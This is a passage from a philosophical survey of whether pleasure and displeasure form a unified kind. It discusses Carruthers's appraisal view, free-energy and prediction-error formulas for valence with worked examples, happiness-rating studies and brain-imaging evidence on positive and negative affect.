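This changes how Carruthers answers the three questions of unity. All pleasures still share the property of representing something as good. Pleasure and displeasure are no longer opposite ends of one scale, as they are for Russell, but people can still weigh them against each other. The shared property is functional and consists in the information the signal carries and what the brain does with it. Carruthers thinks valence can function this way unconsciously, for example by drawing attention to a memory before we are aware of it. When valence is conscious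 we feel it as pleasantness, but the feeling isn't what makes it valence. On the definition used so far, by contrast, valence is the character of a feeling, so an unconscious signal of value would not count.

The account also allows mixed feelings, since the two networks can be active together. Barlassina objects that it allows too many. His proud saint represents her deeds as good and her pride as bad, so the account implies that she should feel pleasure and displeasure at once, yet he describes her as feeling no pleasure. But the case is hypothetical, and some people who disapprove of their own pride probably do enjoy it a little.

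The concession is more damaging to the argument from paracetamol. If one drug can dull both pleasure and displeasure, even though they depend on largely distinct networks, then the fact that paracetamol dulls both toothache and the hurt of rejection cannot show that those two depend on the same network.

Separating positive from negative valence does little to weaken the claim that pleasure is a single kind. Martinez Bedard had also concluded that positive and negative valence may be separate kinds, but she had no good candidate for the mechanism that holds each together. Carruthers's candidate is appraisal. He says that affective states form a homeostatic property cluster, in which an appraisal causes the bodily arousal, the urge to act and the valence, so these tend to occur together. But appraisals respond to the outside world in fear, almost entirely to the body in pain, and to both in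 hunger. "Appraisal" may therefore name a function that several mechanisms perform, and Griffiths's warning about bat wings and bird wings would then apply.

### Whether the signal is felt pleasantness

José Araya's *Against the “non-sensory” view of affective valence* (2018) objects to the view that valence is a signal separate from the senses, and argues that Carruthers's version has problems regardless of its rivals' merits. *Is valence a unitary and amodal natural kind?*, an anonymous abstract for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, goes further and argues that Carruthers conflates two natural kinds. One is felt valence, which the author thinks depends partly on the sense involved. The other is value, an abstract measure that the brain uses to compare options.

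The author's evidence for the first kind comes from several senses. Patches of the nose's smell-detecting tissue differ in how they respond to pleasant and unpleasant odours. Chikazoe and colleagues found that most of the brain responses that go with pleasant and unpleasant tastes are not shared with those for sights. Within vision, the responses depend on the type of stimulus, such as a face or a word. People also show Garner interference between colour and valence, where irrelevant changes in one make it harder to judge the other, so the brain probably doesn't process them separately.

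As for the second kind, the general responses that researchers attribute to valence overlap heavily with those they find when people weigh up different sorts of options. The author concludes that these responses reflect value rather than valence. If so, Carruthers loses two of his three grounds, because the network and the ability to compare a film with a meal would both be evidence about value. Only the paracetamol evidence would still be about pleasantness.

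Carruthers's abstract only sketches his argument, relying on other people's experiments and promising replies to objections without giving them. His view also predicts the overlap between valence and value, since he thinks that valence is a representation of value. He can explain the sense-specific responses too. Patches in the nose may sort odours in a way that helps later appraisal, without themselves being pleasant or unpleasant. He already holds that valence signals act on perception, so some differences in the visual areas may be effects of the general signal.

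Separating the two kinds would require cases where value and pleasantness differ. A person who dreads needles but chooses to be vaccinated seems to be such a case, because the option has high value but the experience feels bad throughout. Carruthers can reply that the thought of being protected is itself pleasant and outweighs the dread, but he would then need a way to detect that pleasure other than by the person's choice.

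## Theories that identify valence with prediction error or free energy

Carruthers explains what a valence signal represents but not how to calculate its strength. Several researchers have proposed formulas for this. If one of these formulas is right, we could calculate how pleasant an experience is from what a brain expected and what then happened, without relying on what the person chose or said. The formulas come from the same theories of the predictive brain that Barrett now draws on, and would supply the computation her account leaves out.

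### Free energy and prediction error

A prediction error is the difference between what a system expected and what occurred. If you expect bathwater at 39 degrees and it is 33, the error is 6 degrees. Some theories use only the size of the error, so water 6 degrees too hot would count the same. Others also use its sign, which matters most for rewards. Someone who expects £5 has a reward prediction error of +£3 if they get £8 and −£4 if they get £1.

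Free energy extends the idea to everything a system senses. On these theories, the brain has a model of what causes its sensations, and the model makes some sensations more probable than others. The surprise of a sensation is the negative logarithm of its probability, so a certain sensation has a surprise of zero and a very improbable one has a large surprise. This is a technical term, and nobody need feel surprised. To calculate surprise exactly, a brain would have to consider every possible cause of what it senses, which is usually impossible. It can calculate free energy (F) instead:

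F = surprise + D

D measures how far the brain's current beliefs about the causes are from the beliefs it should hold, given its model and the evidence. D is never negative, so free energy is never lower than surprise. Under some simplifying assumptions, reducing free energy amounts to reducing prediction error, so in simple examples a single number for error can replace free energy.

A system can reduce free energy by changing its beliefs or by acting. Someone who expects to be warm but feels cold can conclude that he is cold, or he can run a bath and make the expectation come true. In this framework, wanting something is a kind of expecting it. A rabbit that expected in this sense to meet foxes would seek them out and not live long, so surviving rabbits expect to be safe. "Expected" can therefore mean either what a creature thinks will happen or what it needs to happen, and this ambiguity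 matters in explaining why an expected injury still hurts.

### Valence as a fall in error

Joffily and Coricelli (2013), in *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle*, defined valence as the negative rate of change of free energy:

valence = −dF/dt

According to Joffily and Coricelli, a state is pleasant while free energy falls and unpleasant while it rises, and the faster the change, the stronger the valence. Valence is neutral whenever free energy is constant, even at a high level. They mention jokes and magic tricks, which please people most at the moment they understand them.

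They also distinguished emotions by whether the change in free energy is speeding up or slowing down. Hope is a fall in free energy that is speeding up, and happiness is a fall that is slowing down. Fear is a rise that is speeding up, and unhappiness is a rise that is slowing down. Relief comes when a rise turns into a fall, and disappointment when a fall turns into a rise. On this scheme, nobody can go from a negative emotion to a positive one without relief. That seems too strict, since someone can go from boredom to amusement without feeling relieved.

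Joffily and Coricelli thought valence helps a system decide how fast to learn. If free energy is rising, the world has probably changed, so the system should give more weight to recent evidence. They tested this by simulating learners that played a slot machine 320 times. The machine paid out half the time for the first 100 plays. Its chance of paying then switched between 90 and 10 per cent every 20 plays, and the last 100 plays repeated the first 100 outcomes. A learner that assumed the machine never changed settled on a chance of 50 per cent and missed every switch. A learner that used valence to adjust its learning rate followed the switches much like a more complicated learner that explicitly estimated how changeable the machine was.

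The simulation shows that a learner could make good use of this quantity, but not that the quantity is felt. Joffily and Coricelli themselves note that standard optimisation methods make similar adjustments.

One objection to these theories is that surprises can be pleasant, as when an old friend who moved far away suddenly appears at your door. Joffily and Coricelli, who give this example, reply that the brain's model has many levels, each with its own free energy and its own valence. The visit violates your expectations about where people are, which is unpleasant at that level, but it fulfils a more abstract expectation of being close to people you love. They treat expected harm in the same way. A pedestrian who sees a cyclist about to hit him correctly predicts the bicycle's path, which is pleasant at one level, but the approaching bicycle violates his expectation of being safe in the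 street.

This reply makes the theory hard to test, because a theorist can nearly always find some expectation that a pleasant event fulfilled. Joffily and Coricelli accept that tests must assume a particular model of the person's expectations. They suspect that felt valence depends mostly on the higher levels, but call this an intuition.

### Faster or slower than expected

Van de Cruys, in *Affective Value in the Predictive Mind*, and Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2017), in *The feeling of grip*, compare the fall in error with the fall that the system expected:

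valence = actual fall in error − expected fall in error

*Losing Ourselves*, a paper on meditation and the loss of the sense of self, gives a reason for this. How quickly prediction errors fall, compared with what the system expected, indicates how well its way of acting is working and how much to rely on it.

Suppose someone's error at three successive moments is 10, 8 and 7, and she expected it to fall by 2 each time.

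| Step | Actual fall | Valence as the rate of fall | Valence as the fall compared with expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 8 | 2 | +2 | 0 |
| 8 to 7 | 1 | +1 | −1 |

At the last step, Joffily and Coricelli's formula predicts that she will feel good, and the other predicts that she will feel bad. Both predictions are plausible, because a piano student who improves by less than she hoped may be pleased to have improved or frustrated by how little. The formulas may therefore describe two feelings, one about progress and one about the rate of progress.

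Researchers often cite the two formulas as versions of one idea. *How mood tunes prediction*, a paper on depression, treats valence as the rate of change of free energy, but suggests that our overall sense of how things are going depends on how we expect free energy to change. *Affective experience in the predictive mind* (Fernandez Velasco and Loev 2020) identifies valence itself with the expected rate of error reduction. This gives a third answer in our example, where both steps have a valence of +2 as long as she keeps expecting a fall of 2.

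### Confidence and preference

In *Deeply Felt Affect*, Hesp, Smith and colleagues (2021) linked valence to an agent's confidence in its action model, the part of its model it uses to choose what to do. When new evidence makes the agent more confident that its plans will work, it infers that it is in a good state, and when its confidence falls, it infers that it is in a bad one. They call the change in confidence "affective charge".

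In the standard mathematics of active inference (the version of these theories that covers action), each plan has an expected free energy, and lower is better. The agent's average expected free energy changes when evidence alters how likely it thinks it is to follow each plan. For example, if one plan scores 1 and another scores 3, and the agent thinks it is equally likely to follow either, the average is 2. If evidence then raises the probability of the better plan to 75 per cent, the average drops to 1.5. This is an improvement of 0.5, and the agent also becomes more confident about which plan it is following.

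Hesp and colleagues simulated an agent in a T-shaped maze that learned where a reward was and then had to cope when the reward moved. *Free Energy in a Circumplex Model of Emotion* (Pattisapu, Verbelen and colleagues, 2024) reports that positive valence made the agent take more risks, and that moving the reward produced negative valence and more cautious exploration. Hesp and colleagues planned to fit the model to people's behaviour and brain activity next.

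*I like therefore I can, and I can therefore I like* treats affective charge as a change in the rate at which errors fall, and notes that nobody knows which brain mechanism would produce it. *What is mood?* ties positive valence to increases in how precisely the brain can predict the consequences of its actions. The two changes may often occur together, but a person can become more confident in a plan without any change yet in how quickly her errors fall.

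Pattisapu and colleagues wanted a formula that did not involve choosing between plans. They also thought that Joffily and Coricelli had mixed valence with arousal by deriving every emotion from free energy and its rates of change. Their own definition is

valence = utility − expected utility

Each outcome has a preference probability, which expresses how strongly the agent prefers it, and the outcome's utility is the logarithm of that probability. Expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is.

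Suppose a fan's preference probabilities are 0.8 for her team winning a match and 0.2 for it losing, and she thinks the two equally likely. Utility is the natural logarithm of the preference probability, so a win has a utility of −0.223 and a loss −1.609. Her expected utility is the average, −0.916. Valence is the actual utility minus the expected utility, so it is about +0.69 if her team wins and −0.69 if it loses. If she had been 90 per cent sure of a win, her valence would be only +0.14 after a win and −1.25 after a loss. This matches the common experience that favourites enjoy winning less than underdogs do.

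The formula does worse with familiar pleasures. If you take a warm bath every evening and know exactly how it will feel, utility equals expected utility, so the formula gives the bath a valence of zero. Pattisapu and colleagues could reply that the brain never predicts the body perfectly, but the remaining error seems too small to explain why people look forward to their baths.

They identified arousal with how uncertain the agent still is after an observation, and simulated an agent that searches several places for an object. When the agent was sure where the object was and did not find it there, its state moved to the part of Russell's circle labelled anger. When the object was in none of the places and the agent's model did not allow for that, its state moved back and forth between anger and depression. When the model did allow for a missing object, the agent became calm. These emotion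 names come from positions on the circle, so the simulation shows that the formulas for valence and arousal give values that change in sensible directions, but it gives no evidence that the agent felt angry.

### The scale of a Jacobian

In Pattisapu and colleagues' formula, whoever builds the model sets the preferences. Balduzzi, in *Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale* (October 2026), wanted the system itself to determine what is good or bad for it.

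A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. Each row stands for something the system does, such as moving a limb or firing a neuron, and each column for something that influences those actions, such as the strength of a connection between neurons. Each entry gives how much the action changes for a tiny change in the influence. The table's scale is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so a table with the entries 3 and 4 has a scale of 5. The scale is large when the system is highly responsive and zero when nothing changes what it does, which for an animal roughly means death.

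Balduzzi defines valence as the rate of change of the logarithm of this scale, counting only changes that come through the system's internal signals. These include signals from damage receptors, signals of the body's energy reserves, and forecasts that build on them. An animal feels good when its own signals move it away from death and bad when they move it closer. The logarithm makes losses weigh more than equal gains. A fall in scale from 4 to 2 changes the logarithm by −0.69, while a rise from 4 to 6 changes it by +0.41. Balduzzi uses this to explain why bad events affect people more than equally large good ones.

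He counts only internal signals because of cases such as general anaesthesia, which greatly reduces a person's responsiveness but doesn't feel terrible. A stroke can also destroy a large area of cortex painlessly, because brain tissue has no damage receptors.

Balduzzi tested the idea on a simulated body with an energy reserve. When he stopped the body from replenishing the reserve, its valence became negative. When he also blocked the signal of the reserve, the reserve ran down as before, but valence stayed at zero. He compares this to people with long-standing diabetes who no longer get the warning symptoms of low blood sugar. By his own account, this result follows from the definitions and from choices he made by hand. A later experiment is more informative, because the body learned how strongly to respond to injury. It learned to guard the injured part and rest, and its valence became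 more negative the more energy the injury took to repair. When he instead had the body learn to maximise its own scale, injury at first had positive valence, but the body then used up its reserve and lost the injured tissue.

A hot bath is a difficulty for Balduzzi's theory because it feels good but can leave someone drowsy and less responsive, probably in part through signals from the body. Anxiety poses the opposite difficulty because it feels bad but makes people jumpy. Balduzzi says that scale measures how broadly a system responds, not its arousal, and that arousal may narrow responsiveness to a few things. That might explain anxiety, but it doesn't explain the bath unless drowsiness somehow broadens responsiveness. Researchers could check both cases with the method Balduzzi suggests, which estimates scale from the size of the brain's response to magnetic pulses.

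### What happiness ratings show

The best data on feelings and prediction errors come from gambling tasks. Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, had people choose between safe sums and gambles, and repeatedly asked how happy they were at that moment. PsyPost gives the number of people in the laboratory study as 26. *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms* sets out the equation, which adds up four parts:

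happiness now = w₀ + w₁(safe rewards) + w₂(expected values) + w₃(prediction errors)

The first part, w₀, is a person's baseline. The other three are running totals of the safe rewards the person chose, the expected values of the gambles she chose, and the prediction errors, which are the differences between each gamble's outcome and its expected value. If a gamble pays £2 or nothing with equal chances, its expected value is £1, so a win is an error of +£1 and a loss an error of −£1. A forgetting factor between 0 and 1 makes older events count less. If it is 0.6, a win three rounds ago counts about a fifth as much as a win now. The researchers fit the weights to each person's ratings.

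Rutledge and colleagues found that recent expectations and prediction errors explained people's happiness during a task, but how much they had earned did not. According to the Rutledge Lab's *An equation to predict happiness*, activity in the striatum during the task could predict changes in happiness, and the results held up in 18,420 people who played a smartphone version. FORRT's record of attempts to repeat the study, *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, lists one preregistered replication, by Vanhasbroeck and colleagues in 2021, which mostly confirmed the results.

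This is good evidence that happiness depends on doing better than expected, at least when people gamble for money. It fits Pattisapu and colleagues' formula better than it fits the others. But the equation also includes safe rewards and expected values, so happiness depends on more than prediction error. The influence of past events also fades gradually, so happiness in the equation is more like a running total of good and bad surprises than a reaction to the latest one.

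Eran Eldar and his colleagues similarly proposed in *Mood as Representation of Momentum* that mood depends on the cumulative impact of unexpected outcomes. They point out that money changes mood in the laboratory, and that outside it people's moods vary with sports results and the amount of sunshine. If mood works like this, a momentary feeling and a lasting mood are different quantities, because the mood reflects the accumulated effect of many outcomes.

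Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, separated two kinds of error that the earlier task had combined. The size of a reward in their task was unrelated to how likely it was, so only the chance of winning was worth learning. Happiness followed errors about the chance of winning but not errors about the amount won. This favours theories on which valence helps with learning over theories on which it measures reward. But the direction of this effect is a problem for the simplest version of Joffily and Coricelli's theory. Someone who wins when she expected to lose is happy despite having made a large error, so the theory again needs an expectation at another level that the win fulfils.

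*A link between age, affect, and predictions?* explains that perception studies tend to link successful prediction to positive feeling, so people feel better when the error is smaller. In gambling, a large error pleases people if it is in their favour. The perception studies concern only the size of the error, while the gambling studies also concern its sign. One formula could cover both only if it specified when the sign matters.

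This evidence comes from short tasks, so it doesn't tell us whether a bath and a win that involve equal prediction errors are equally pleasant. Joffily and Coricelli suggested a more direct test, which is to record error signals in the brain, calculate how fast they change and compare the result with what people say they feel. Rutledge's studies come close, but they use reward errors, which are not the rate of change of free energy.

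### Adding up a life

Joffily and Coricelli's formula has an odd consequence for anyone who wants to total the good and bad in a life. If valence is exactly −dF/dt, its sum from birth (time 0) to death (time T) is

∫ −(dF/dt) dt = F(0) − F(T)

If valence is the fall in free energy from one moment to the next, total valence over time depends only on the first and last values of free energy, because the values in between cancel out. If free energy goes from 10 to 8 to 7, the valences are +2 and +1, which total 3. If it goes from 10 to 30 to 2 to 7, the valences are −20, +28 and −5, which also total 3. So a quiet life and a life with a terrible decade followed by a recovery have the same total valence if they begin and end with the same free energy. This also holds at each level of the brain's model, and for any sum of the levels with fixed weights.

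Few hedonists could accept this, because it implies that relieving someone's suffering adds nothing to their total unless it changes how much error remains when they die. It also limits lifetime happiness, since error cannot fall below zero and so nobody's total could exceed the error they began with.

A defender could say that people feel a rise in free energy more strongly than an equal fall. If rises count double, the life with errors of 10, 30, 2 and 7 totals −22, while the quiet one still totals 3. The middle of a life then matters, but only because each setback lowers the total by more than the recovery raises it, so the best possible life has no setbacks. A defender could also avoid the result by comparing falls with expected falls. In the original example the total becomes 3 − 4, or −1, because she expected a fall of 4 and got 3. Two people with identical errors would then have better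 or worse lives depending on how much progress they expected.

Pattisapu and colleagues' formula has a different problem, which is that an agent's expected valence before an outcome is always zero, because it equals expected utility minus expected utility. If the agent's predictions are accurate, its valence will therefore average about zero over many outcomes. Someone with a very good life would feel no better on average than someone with a miserable one, as long as both predicted their outcomes accurately.

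Balduzzi's theory avoids the cancellation in general because it counts only the changes that internal signals produce, so a person could feel an injury but not the recovery. In his simplest model, however, only the energy signal changes, and the total again depends only on its starting and ending values. The total falls without limit as the signalled reserve approaches zero, though a starving animal would presumably lose consciousness before then.

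### Steady pleasures and pains

Steady pain and pleasure are probably the most serious objection to theories that identify valence with the rate of change of prediction error. A toothache can be as bad at midnight as it was at noon, but if the error has not changed, these theories give it a valence of zero. They do the same for the pleasure of an hour in a warm bath.

One reply is that such feelings aren't steady. People get used to baths, and Balduzzi points out that weak continuous pain fades, while stronger pain intensifies as the nervous system becomes more sensitive. He accepts that it would count against his theory if pain persisted while its signals stayed constant. This test is clear but hard to carry out, because researchers would need to measure every relevant signal.

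The comparison with expectation does better with pain. If the body expects the error from a damaged tooth to fall by 2 each hour and it doesn't fall, valence is −2 every hour for as long as this continues. But a good predictor should learn that the pain is not going away and stop expecting the error to fall, and then the tooth should stop hurting. People with chronic pain often know it will continue, and it still hurts. A defender could say that evolution has fixed this expectation so that learning cannot change it. That would explain lasting pain, but a steady pleasure would require the brain to keep expecting things to get worse, which is hard to believe of someone relaxing in a bath.

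Joffily and Coricelli give their simulated learner a mood setting, which they describe as a lasting valenced level with no clear object. When they set it to −0.13 in one simulation, a learner with no other emotional response could follow changes in the machine. But they chose this number, and the rate of change of free energy does not explain it. The baseline in Rutledge's equation is similar. Both suggest that feeling good involves more than changes in free energy.

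### Whether the formulas describe one quantity

| Account | What makes a state pleasant | When nothing changes |
|---|---|---|
| Joffily and Coricelli | Free energy is falling | Neutral |
| Van de Cruys; Kiverstein and colleagues | Error falls faster than expected | Bad if the system expected a fall |
| Hesp and colleagues | Evidence increases confidence in one's plans | No new charge, though the agent's belief that it is doing well might last |
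| Pattisapu and colleagues | The outcome is better than expected | Neutral if the system expected the outcome |
| Balduzzi | Internal signals increase responsiveness | Neutral |

These quantities are related. In the example of the match, we can treat the negative of expected utility, 0.916, as the fan's error before the result, and the negative of the utility of winning, 0.223, as her error afterwards. Her valence of +0.69 is then the fall in her error, as in Joffily and Coricelli's formula. If a system expects no change in error, the formula that compares the actual fall in error with the expected fall gives the same results as theirs.

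But the formulas agree only in special cases and can give opposite answers, as they do when the error falls from 8 to 7, so at most one of them can be exactly what valence is. Or each may describe a different way of feeling good, such as making progress, being pleasantly surprised or feeling in control. *Metacognitive Feelings* describes theories about bodily signals, like Barrett's, as complementary to theories about changes in error, because theories of the first kind explain how the brain regulates the body and those of the second give a computational equivalent of valence. That may be right, but it doesn't help to choose among the formulas for error.

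A single formula may still give a person more than one valence. Joffily and Coricelli assign a valence to each level of the brain's model and do not say how to combine them. The bath would reduce error mostly at levels that model the body, and the win at levels that model the game. The two pleasures would share a property and be comparable, because free energy has the same units at every level. Pleasure and displeasure would be opposite directions on one scale, but a person could have both at once at different levels, as when the friend arrives. The person's overall feeling would then depend on weights that the theory doesn't provide, as with the price index.

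### Valence in any material

If one of the formulas is right, valence is a functional kind, a category whose members do the same thing but may be made of different things. Clocks are an example, since some use springs and others use quartz crystals. Joffily and Coricelli's formula does not refer to neurons, so a rat, an octopus or a machine could have valence in the same sense.

Griffiths warns that shared function is a poor guide to shared mechanisms. A precise formula for valence partly answers him, because whatever follows from the formula is true of everything it applies to. If valence is −dF/dt, the rate at which free energy falls, then an octopus's total valence over its life, like a human's, depends only on its free energy at the start and end. But discoveries about which drugs dull pleasure, or where in the brain it occurs, would not carry over in this way, and these make up most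 of what scientists know about pleasure.

A purely functional theory may also apply to too many things. Joffily and Coricelli think a system can have valence without representing it, so a weather model whose forecasts are improving would have positive valence, though most people would say it feels nothing. One could require the system to be conscious, but then the formula would only identify which conscious states are pleasant, and we would need another explanation of why they feel like anything.

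Jiang and Luo (2025), in *Valence Computation as Higher-order Inference via Conceptual Self-Processing*, argue that prediction errors alone cannot account for the subjective, evaluative quality of emotion, so they add value judgements that involve a person's self-concept. *Geometric Hyperscanning of Affect under Active Inference* (Hinrichs, Albarracin and colleagues, 2025) builds on their work and defines valence as an error in the agent's model of itself, multiplied by how much the situation matters to the self, plus a share of the valence the agent remembers from similar situations. Tying valence to the self in this way fits pride and embarrassment well, but it is hard to apply to a newborn's pleasure in warm milk, which probably involves little or no self-concept.

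Balduzzi requires instead that the system be a single subject that runs down unless it acts to sustain itself. This rules out language models, which do nothing to maintain their own power supply. It also rules out a computer that simulates his model body, because the computer gets its power from outside. A robot might qualify if it were a subject, its responsiveness declined gradually with its battery, and it had learned to recharge itself. On his view, valence could occur in many materials, but running the right program would not be enough to produce it.

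## What brain imaging shows about positive and negative affect

If researchers knew how the brain represents valence, they could choose among the formulas for it more easily. Imaging bears on two of the three questions about unity: whether pleasure and displeasure lie on one scale, and whether all pleasures share a neural property. Most imaging studies have addressed the question about the scale.

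### Three hypotheses

The bipolarity hypothesis holds, as Russell did, that valence is a single scale running from unpleasant through neutral to pleasant. If this is right, activity in some brain region should steadily rise or fall as a person's feelings move along that scale.

The best-known version of the bivalence hypothesis comes from the psychologists John Cacioppo and Gary Berntson, who proposed that the brain evaluates the good and bad aspects of a situation with separate systems. These systems usually work in opposition, but both can be active at once, as when an animal finds food near a predator. Cacioppo and Berntson also thought that the positive system is slightly more active when little is happening, which encourages exploration, and that the negative system's response rises faster as stimuli become more intense.

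Barrett and Bliss-Moreau proposed the third hypothesis, the affective workspace, in which one flexible set of brain regions takes part in both positive and negative feeling. Neurons in these regions combine differently on each occasion, so the same neuron might contribute to pleasure one day and displeasure the next. Even the pleasure of seeing a friend at work may involve different neurons from the pleasure of seeing her at a pub.

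| Hypothesis | How a region should respond | What the largest meta-analysis found |
|---|---|---|
| Bipolarity | More to pleasant than to neutral, and more to neutral than to unpleasant, or the reverse | One candidate region |
| Bivalence | To pleasant things only, or to unpleasant things only | No such region |
| Affective workspace | To both, more than to neutral things | Many such regions |

### The meta-analysis

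Lindquist, Satpute, Barrett and colleagues (2016), in *The Brain Basis of Positive and Negative Affect*, tested the three hypotheses using a database of 397 studies from 1993 to 2011, with 6,827 participants and 914 contrasts. A contrast compares brain activity in two conditions, such as looking at pleasant and at neutral pictures. The counts they list for the analysis itself add up to 446 contrasts: 255 of negative against neutral, 110 of positive against neutral, 45 that looked for more activity in negative than in positive conditions, and 36 that looked for the opposite.

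Papers usually report the coordinates of the points where two conditions differed most. Lindquist and colleagues drew a 12-millimetre sphere around each point and calculated, for every place in the brain, what proportion of contrasts had reported a point nearby. They gave more weight to larger and more rigorous studies. To find which proportions were higher than chance, they ran 5,000 simulations that scattered the same clusters of points at random.

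A bipolar region should differ more between pleasant and unpleasant conditions than between pleasant and neutral ones, so studies should detect it more often when they compare pleasant with unpleasant. Only one area fitted this pattern, in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, on the lower inner surface of the frontal lobes. The test was partial, because too few studies report decreases in activity to show whether the area becomes less active than normal when people feel bad.

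In Lindquist and colleagues' meta-analysis of brain imaging studies, no region responded only to positive affect or only to negative affect. Many regions responded to both more than to neutral conditions, including the amygdala, anterior insula, ventral striatum, thalamus and parts of the orbitofrontal cortex. About 22 per cent of the positive contrasts and 21 per cent of the negative ones reported activation in or near the right amygdala. The left amygdala and left anterior insula responded to both, but more to negative affect. Lindquist and colleagues also trained a computer program to tell from a contrast's coordinates whether it had used positive or negative material, and the program was right 52 per cent of the time, no better than guessing.

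They concluded that, at the level of whole regions, the evidence supports the workspace.

### Why shared regions settle little

Lindquist and colleagues themselves raised the main alternative explanation, arousal. Pleasant and unpleasant pictures both tend to be more arousing than neutral ones, so a region that tracks only arousal would respond to both. Other studies have linked stronger activity in the amygdala and anterior insula to more intense feelings of arousal. If arousal explains the results, much of the "workspace" might be unrelated to valence, and the best candidate for representing valence would be the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which behaved as the bipolarity hypothesis predicts. Lindquist and colleagues argued that arousal was less of a problem because they combined many kinds of study. But combining studies removes a bias only if it differs from one study to the next,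 and most emotional material is more arousing than neutral material.

Trambaiolli, Biazoli and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting affective valence using cortical hemodynamic signals*, ran into the same problem. They shone near-infrared light through the scalps of 49 people to measure blood oxygen at the surface of the brain while the participants looked at emotional pictures or imagined emotional events. A computer program could tell positive from neutral pictures 85 per cent of the time and negative from neutral ones 82 per cent of the time. For imagined events, both figures were about 90 per cent. But it could tell positive from negative only 58 per cent of the time for pictures and 45 per cent for imagined events, when guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. By the statistics in their table, 58 per cent is better than chance, though they write that neither result was significant.

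Trambaiolli and colleagues took this to support the workspace hypothesis. Arousal explains the result just as well, since the participants rated the positive and negative pictures about twice as intense as the neutral ones. A program trained on brain responses to pictures also failed on imagined events, and could not even tell emotional ones from neutral ones, which is surprising if one network serves both. The method measures only the surface of the brain, though, so it misses the amygdala and the striatum.

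The evidence against bivalence is also weaker than it looks. Lindquist and colleagues deliberately chose a demanding test, in which a region for positive affect had to be active more often in the 36 contrasts of positive over negative than in the 255 of negative over neutral. With only 36 contrasts, a modest preference would be easy to miss. They also left out studies of reward and loss because they considered wanting a reward different from enjoying it. An earlier meta-analysis of the orbitofrontal cortex had found that monetary gains tended to activate its inner part and losses its outer part. Lindquist and colleagues accept that they may have missed this pattern because they excluded such studies.

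A more basic difficulty, which also weakened Carruthers's argument from a shared network, is that scanners pool signals from many neurons. Each measurement of blood oxygen covers a voxel, a block of brain a few millimetres across, and a voxel that contains neurons for both pleasure and displeasure responds to both. Single-cell recordings in monkeys suggest that the two kinds of neuron often lie side by side. Cacioppo and Berntson's two systems could therefore both run through every region in the workspace without the meta-analysis detecting either.

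Two systems could also share regions but connect them differently. *Affect and the Brain's Functional Organization*, a study of brain activity at rest, related people's levels of positive and negative affect to the connections between their brain regions. Several regions were related to both kinds of affect, but no single connection was. In the medial prefrontal cortex, positive affect was related to connections with the cerebellum, thalamus and caudate, and negative affect to connections with an area that helps plan movement. This is consistent with two networks that share regions. It's only moderate evidence, because two sets of significant results can fail to overlap just because some real connections narrowly missed the significance threshold.

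Even if the workspace hypothesis is true, it is little evidence about whether pleasure is one thing. The brain would use the workspace for both the bath and the win, but also for a toothache. The neurons active during the bath might have no more in common with those active during the win than with those active during the toothache. Or one signal might recur in every pleasure. The list of active regions would look the same in either case.

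### Patterns within the shared regions

Pattern analysis can sometimes detect differences that averaging hides. In a stadium where home and away fans sit mixed together, a noise meter above each block of seats would jump whichever team scored. But if some blocks had a few more home fans, the pattern across the meters would differ slightly between home and away goals.

Chikazoe, Lee and colleagues applied this idea in their 2014 paper *Population coding of affect across stimuli, modalities and individuals*. Sixteen people in a scanner looked at 128 pictures and rated each on separate scales for positivity and negativity. The overall level of activity showed the usual overlap between the two. Of the voxels in the orbitofrontal cortex that responded to either rating, 76 per cent responded to both, 17 per cent only to positivity and 7 per cent only to negativity.

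The researchers then compared the patterns of activity for every pair of pictures. In the orbitofrontal cortex, pictures that people rated as similarly pleasant produced similar patterns, and very pleasant and very unpleasant pictures produced the least similar ones. If the area tracked only arousal, the two extremes would have produced similar patterns. Patterns in the early visual cortex reflected features such as brightness, and patterns further forward in the temporal lobe mostly reflected whether a picture showed something animate.

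The same people also tasted sweet, sour, salty and bitter liquids of equal intensity, and a tasteless one. A picture and a taste produced more similar activity patterns in the orbitofrontal cortex when they were similarly pleasant. The average effect was fairly large, at about 0.75 times its standard deviation across people (Cohen's d). Other areas represented pleasantness for only one sense, such as part of the insula for taste. So the brain seems to represent pleasantness both in a general form and in forms specific to each sense.

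Chikazoe and colleagues tested whether people share the general form by predicting each person's patterns from those of the others. Chance was 50 per cent. Accuracy was 55.6 per cent for the pleasantness of pictures, 54.2 per cent when they predicted tastes from pictures, and 54.6 per cent when they predicted pictures from tastes. By comparison, they identified which picture someone was seeing with 80 per cent accuracy from patterns in the temporal lobe.

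Lindquist and colleagues replied that these margins are tiny, and that the pleasant and unpleasant pictures may have differed in how arousing they were. The margins are indeed small, but predicting one brain from another is hard, and a small margin can still reflect a real signal. The arousal objection is less convincing for the tastes, because the researchers had equalised their intensity. *Separable and integrated pleasantness coding for appetitive and aversive odors* addressed the objection more directly by measuring the effects of valence and salience (roughly, how far a smell is from neutral in either direction) together. Activity patterns in the orbitofrontal and ventromedial prefrontal cortex reflected both.

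There is now similar evidence for the amygdala, which the meta-analysis had classed as responding to both kinds of affect. In *Valence Encoding Signals in the Human Amygdala and the Willingness to Eat*, 30 people rated how much they liked various foods, and patterns in the amygdala reflected the ratings, with a Cohen's d of 0.5. The primary visual cortex, used as a control, showed no such effect.

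The evidence for a code shared across the senses is more mixed. *Representations of modality-specific affective processing* (2014) used pictures and sounds, and could detect valence within each sense but not from one sense to the other. Its participants didn't have to judge how pleasant anything was, whereas Chikazoe's participants rated every picture and drink. The shared code may therefore appear mainly when people evaluate things, which would fit the suggestion that it represents value for making choices. In *Identifying Core Affect in Individuals from fMRI Responses*, a program trained on some people's brain scans could identify the valence and arousal of audiovisual clips from other people's scans. But every clip combined sight and sound, so this doesn't test whether the code carries over from one to the other.

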